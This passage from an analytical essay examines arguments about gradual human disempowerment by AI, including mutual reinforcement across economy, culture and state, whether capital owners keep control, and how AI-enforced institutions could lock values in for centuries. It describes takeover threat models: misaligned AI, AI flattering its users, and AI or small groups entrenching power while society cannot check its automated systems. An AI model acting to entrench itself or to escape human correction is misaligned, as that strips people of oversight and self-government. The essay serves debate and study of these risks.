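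Societies have also been able to recover because their rulers depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this dependence eventually brought down even the worst regimes if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government with automated police and factories might survive a general strike, but it would need AI that can run an economy and use force, which is far beyond what the inspectorate's risk-scoring software can do. An ordinary loss of skill, even in every ministry, would leave people able to strike, vote and revolt.

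### How a loss could spread

A widespread loss of human influence is easier to explain if failures in one part of society cause failures in others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other in this way. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for weaker rules and persuading the public that the change is good. The new rules and attitudes then make it easier to replace more workers.

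One objection is that the same links can also repair damage, as when states regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, raised this in an exchange about the paper. He asked why three domains that start out healthy wouldn't keep one another healthy.

Kulveit and colleagues reply, in part, that these links have no built-in tendency to favour human interests. They cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both governments and culture. The example shows the harm these links can do, but the links also helped to correct it. Scientists publicised the danger, American states sued the companies, and smoking became much less acceptable. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in the early 2020s. The correction took decades and depended on people in laboratories,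 courts and legislatures.

Whether damage grows or fades depends on how strong the links are compared with each domain's ability to repair itself. In an invented example, each domain repairs 30% of its own loss of human influence every year, but also suffers new losses equal to 10% of the loss in each of the other two. If the economy starts with a loss of 10 points and the other two with none, a year later the economy has a loss of 7, and culture and the state have 1 each. The total has fallen from 10 to 9, and it keeps falling by 10% a year. If each link passes on 20% instead, the total rises to 11 after a year and keeps growing. Even with these stronger links, the total would shrink if each domain repaired half of its own loss every year.

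Nobody has measured these rates for real societies, so the mutual-reinforcement argument shows only that a spiral is possible. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairs can move the problem elsewhere, for example from the economy to the state. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, people have an income again. But the government no longer needs their taxes, and they depend on it for food and rent.

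They also have an argument that doesn't rely on damage spreading. AI could replace human work in companies, ministries and the media at the same time, because it is cheaper or better in each of them. No domain would then be strong enough to help the others recover. This seems more convincing than the spiral, since it needs only a common cause. It also fits the inspectorate, whose director bought the software for much the same reasons a bank or newspaper might.

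### Whether owners would keep control

Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people who still own capital after human wages disappear would remain powerful. AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among AI systems might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the income at more than 50%.

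Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies would lose control unless their AI was *misaligned*, meaning it pursued something other than what people intended. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders where competition was leading, and the leaders would be few enough to agree on a way out. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either.

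Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the argument still holds if the word means only that AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution and not any particular official, so officials could end up only approving what the AI proposed. If the AI obeyed the president personally, that would be a move towards dictatorship, which many people would resist.

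Kulveit's example of formal power without real power is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in setting customs duties and spending the money, while today's king has almost none. Another commenter objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne to a rival whom Parliament then accepted on stricter terms. This makes the example closer to a forced takeover than a gradual one. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served a state's official purposes would neglect its citizens.

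David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, thinks that leaders might notice and carry on anyway. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Anyone who refused could lose out to those who accepted, and so might never get the chance to protect the long-term future. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to share the benefits, and no division is obviously right. Countries sometimes fail to make deals that would benefit them all, although the prospect of losing everything would be a much stronger reason to agree than most negotiators have.

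David Duvenaud, also an author of the paper, pointed out that people who lived entirely on what they owned would be vulnerable. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but if she couldn't earn a wage, a single theft, bad law or financial crash could leave her with nothing. He added that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in several leading AI companies. *Capital in the 22nd Century* makes the related point that small savers can't always buy the same investments as the very rich. But as Davidson answered, such restrictions concentrate wealth among the investors who have access rather than transferring it to AI.

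Davidson then made the best case he could for the opposite side. In his scenario, about twenty companies and several rival blocs develop AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to systems that tell them unwelcome truths. Leaders come to believe whatever justifies competing harder, and those who see the danger control a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural changes on that scale were unlikely.

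His objection is strong against the claim that every human would lose power, but it does little to show that most people would keep it. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled the economy, the police and the media, nearly everybody else would be disempowered, whether or not the AI was aligned. That small group would have good reason to prevent a pandemic, which could kill its own members, but less reason to inspect a cannery whose food it never ate.

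Davidson also questions whether giving up control is necessarily bad, since well-aligned AI might govern more wisely and less selfishly than people do. A comment on Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that AI agents might deserve control of the future as much as human children do. These are serious ethical positions, but people who adopted them and later found they had trusted the wrong systems would want some way to take control back.

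### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning nearly everything at the start of an economic revolution doesn't guarantee owning much at the end. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats held most of Europe's wealth and dominated its politics. Factories and railways needed heavy investment, which the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to provide. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries without a violent revolution.

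According to Millidge, this happened partly because the new wealth took forms that the old owners didn't understand. A landlord knew roughly what a field could yield, so he could charge a tenant nearly all the surplus as rent. He couldn't judge what a factory would earn, so the factory's owner kept more of the profit. Buying a share of everything would not have solved this, because much of the growth came from small new firms that outsiders could hardly find. Owners also know much less about a business than its managers do. If AI systems ran companies at great speed in unfamiliar industries, human shareholders might lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

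Millidge adds that if owners lose even 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. It falls to half its original size after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. He calls it essentially impossible for the original owners to keep control of a dynamic economy unless they capture all of its new value.

That conclusion is too strong, because wealth can also flow back. Let *h* be the human share of all wealth. In each round, people lose 1% of what they hold, and taxes return a fraction *τ* of what AI systems hold:

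next *h* = 0.99*h* + *τ*(1 − *h*)

The human share then settles at *τ*/(*τ* + 0.01). If taxes return 4% each round, people keep 80% permanently. If taxes return nothing, the human share falls towards zero, as Millidge says. The outcome therefore depends on whether governments keep collecting the tax for people's benefit. Kulveit worries about this dependence on the state.

The newcomers who overtook the aristocracy were also people and had a legal right to own factories. AI systems have no such right, and governments could keep refusing it. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force anyone to let AI own property, since people can tell their AI to make as much money as possible for them. Millidge himself says there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act independently of human wishes. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase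 in autonomy.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for nearly the opposite prediction. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, and today's distribution of wealth stays as it is. If existing owners can earn as much as newcomers, the likely danger is permanent inequality among people. If they can't, AI systems or their managers could gradually gain control. Millidge expects this to take decades or even centuries, and thinks most people could be much richer in the meantime.

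### What could make it last for centuries

Most of these arguments describe how people could lose power, but not how long the loss would last. Past states are a poor precedent for permanence. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities since 3400 BCE, includes nearly 700 large ones that survived at least fifty years, and most of those lasted only a few centuries.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make much more stable institutions possible, including ones that could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. They call a feature of society locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply. An inspectorate that nobody has rebuilt after fifty years might not count as locked in, because somebody could still rebuild it in the next fifty.

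The first requirement is to preserve the values accurately. People can only guess what the writers of an old constitution would have thought of a new problem, but an institution could store an entire AI system that understood the constitution and consult it unchanged a thousand years later. Keeping several copies would protect the system from damage. If one copy has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer, the majority of three independent copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This protection fails if all the copies share a fault.

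The institution must also keep acting on those values. Human officials have their own ambitions, and each generation thinks differently from the last. AI officials could be more reliable if engineers learned to align them. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state, or have the original version judge its successors' actions. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others, because AI systems that learn from experience might change in ways nobody foresaw.

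Finally, nobody must be able to overthrow the institution. Foreign armies, rebellions and new technologies have ended many regimes, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. An institution that dominated the world, had no foreign rivals and controlled a loyal automated army could avoid most of these dangers. The deaths of leaders may matter less than expected. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

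They argue that such an institution is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill considers it fairly likely that events this century will have extremely long-lasting effects. He adds that a balance of power could also become permanent if advanced technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer.

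MacAskill also thinks that rulers could build up to permanence in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. This depends on rulers getting better at staying in power faster than new threats arise. If each stage has a 10% chance of failing, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing.

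*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his case for persistence surprisingly robust, but objects that he gives no evidence that these lasting effects would predictably make the future better or worse. The fifth premise requires only that the effects persist. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson replies to an earlier version of the argument. He says that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, "forever" is the wrong word, but people living under such a power could hardly plan around competition that distant.

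### Frozen values and lost skills

These arguments about extreme stability don't fit the inspectorate very well. They concern institutions that are very good at protecting what they value. The inspectorate is stuck because nobody in it can do the job any more, and an incompetent institution is usually bad at defending itself too.

| Condition | What keeps it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
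| One country has lost a skill | Nobody there gains enough by restoring it | Help from abroad, a rival or a new government |
| Every country has lost it | There is also nobody left to learn from | Rediscovery by a later generation |
| A few people rule through loyal AI | The rulers' wishes, and the force to impose them | Conflict among the rulers, or a change of mind |
| AI systems enforce values that nobody can revise | Copies, constant checks and control of force | A stronger outsider, or a fault that every copy shares |

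A lost skill can stay lost for a long time without anybody enforcing the loss. Builders in western Europe largely stopped using Roman-style concrete after the western empire fell, and engineers didn't develop a comparable cement that set under water until the 1750s. But nothing prevented them from relearning the skill earlier, and once they had a strong enough reason, they relearned it without a teacher. People also invented food inspection without experienced inspectors to learn from.

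People would recover a lost skill sooner if more of them tried. If one country has a 1% chance each year of recovering the skill, there is a 37% chance it will still lack it after a century. If fifty such countries try independently and the others can copy whoever succeeds first, the chance that all of them still lack it after ten years is less than 1%. The loss would therefore last for many centuries only if people stopped trying, perhaps because they no longer wanted to or because somebody had the power to stop them.

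The most plausible route from the inspectorate to permanent disempowerment may therefore be indirect. While a society can't check its automated systems, it is less able to notice that a small group, or the systems themselves, are becoming impossible to remove. Suppose that each year the society has a 1% chance of recovering its skills, and there is a 0.25% chance that a group or system entrenches its power. Entrenchment would then happen before recovery one time in five. If recovery were ten times as likely each year, entrenchment would happen first about one time in forty.
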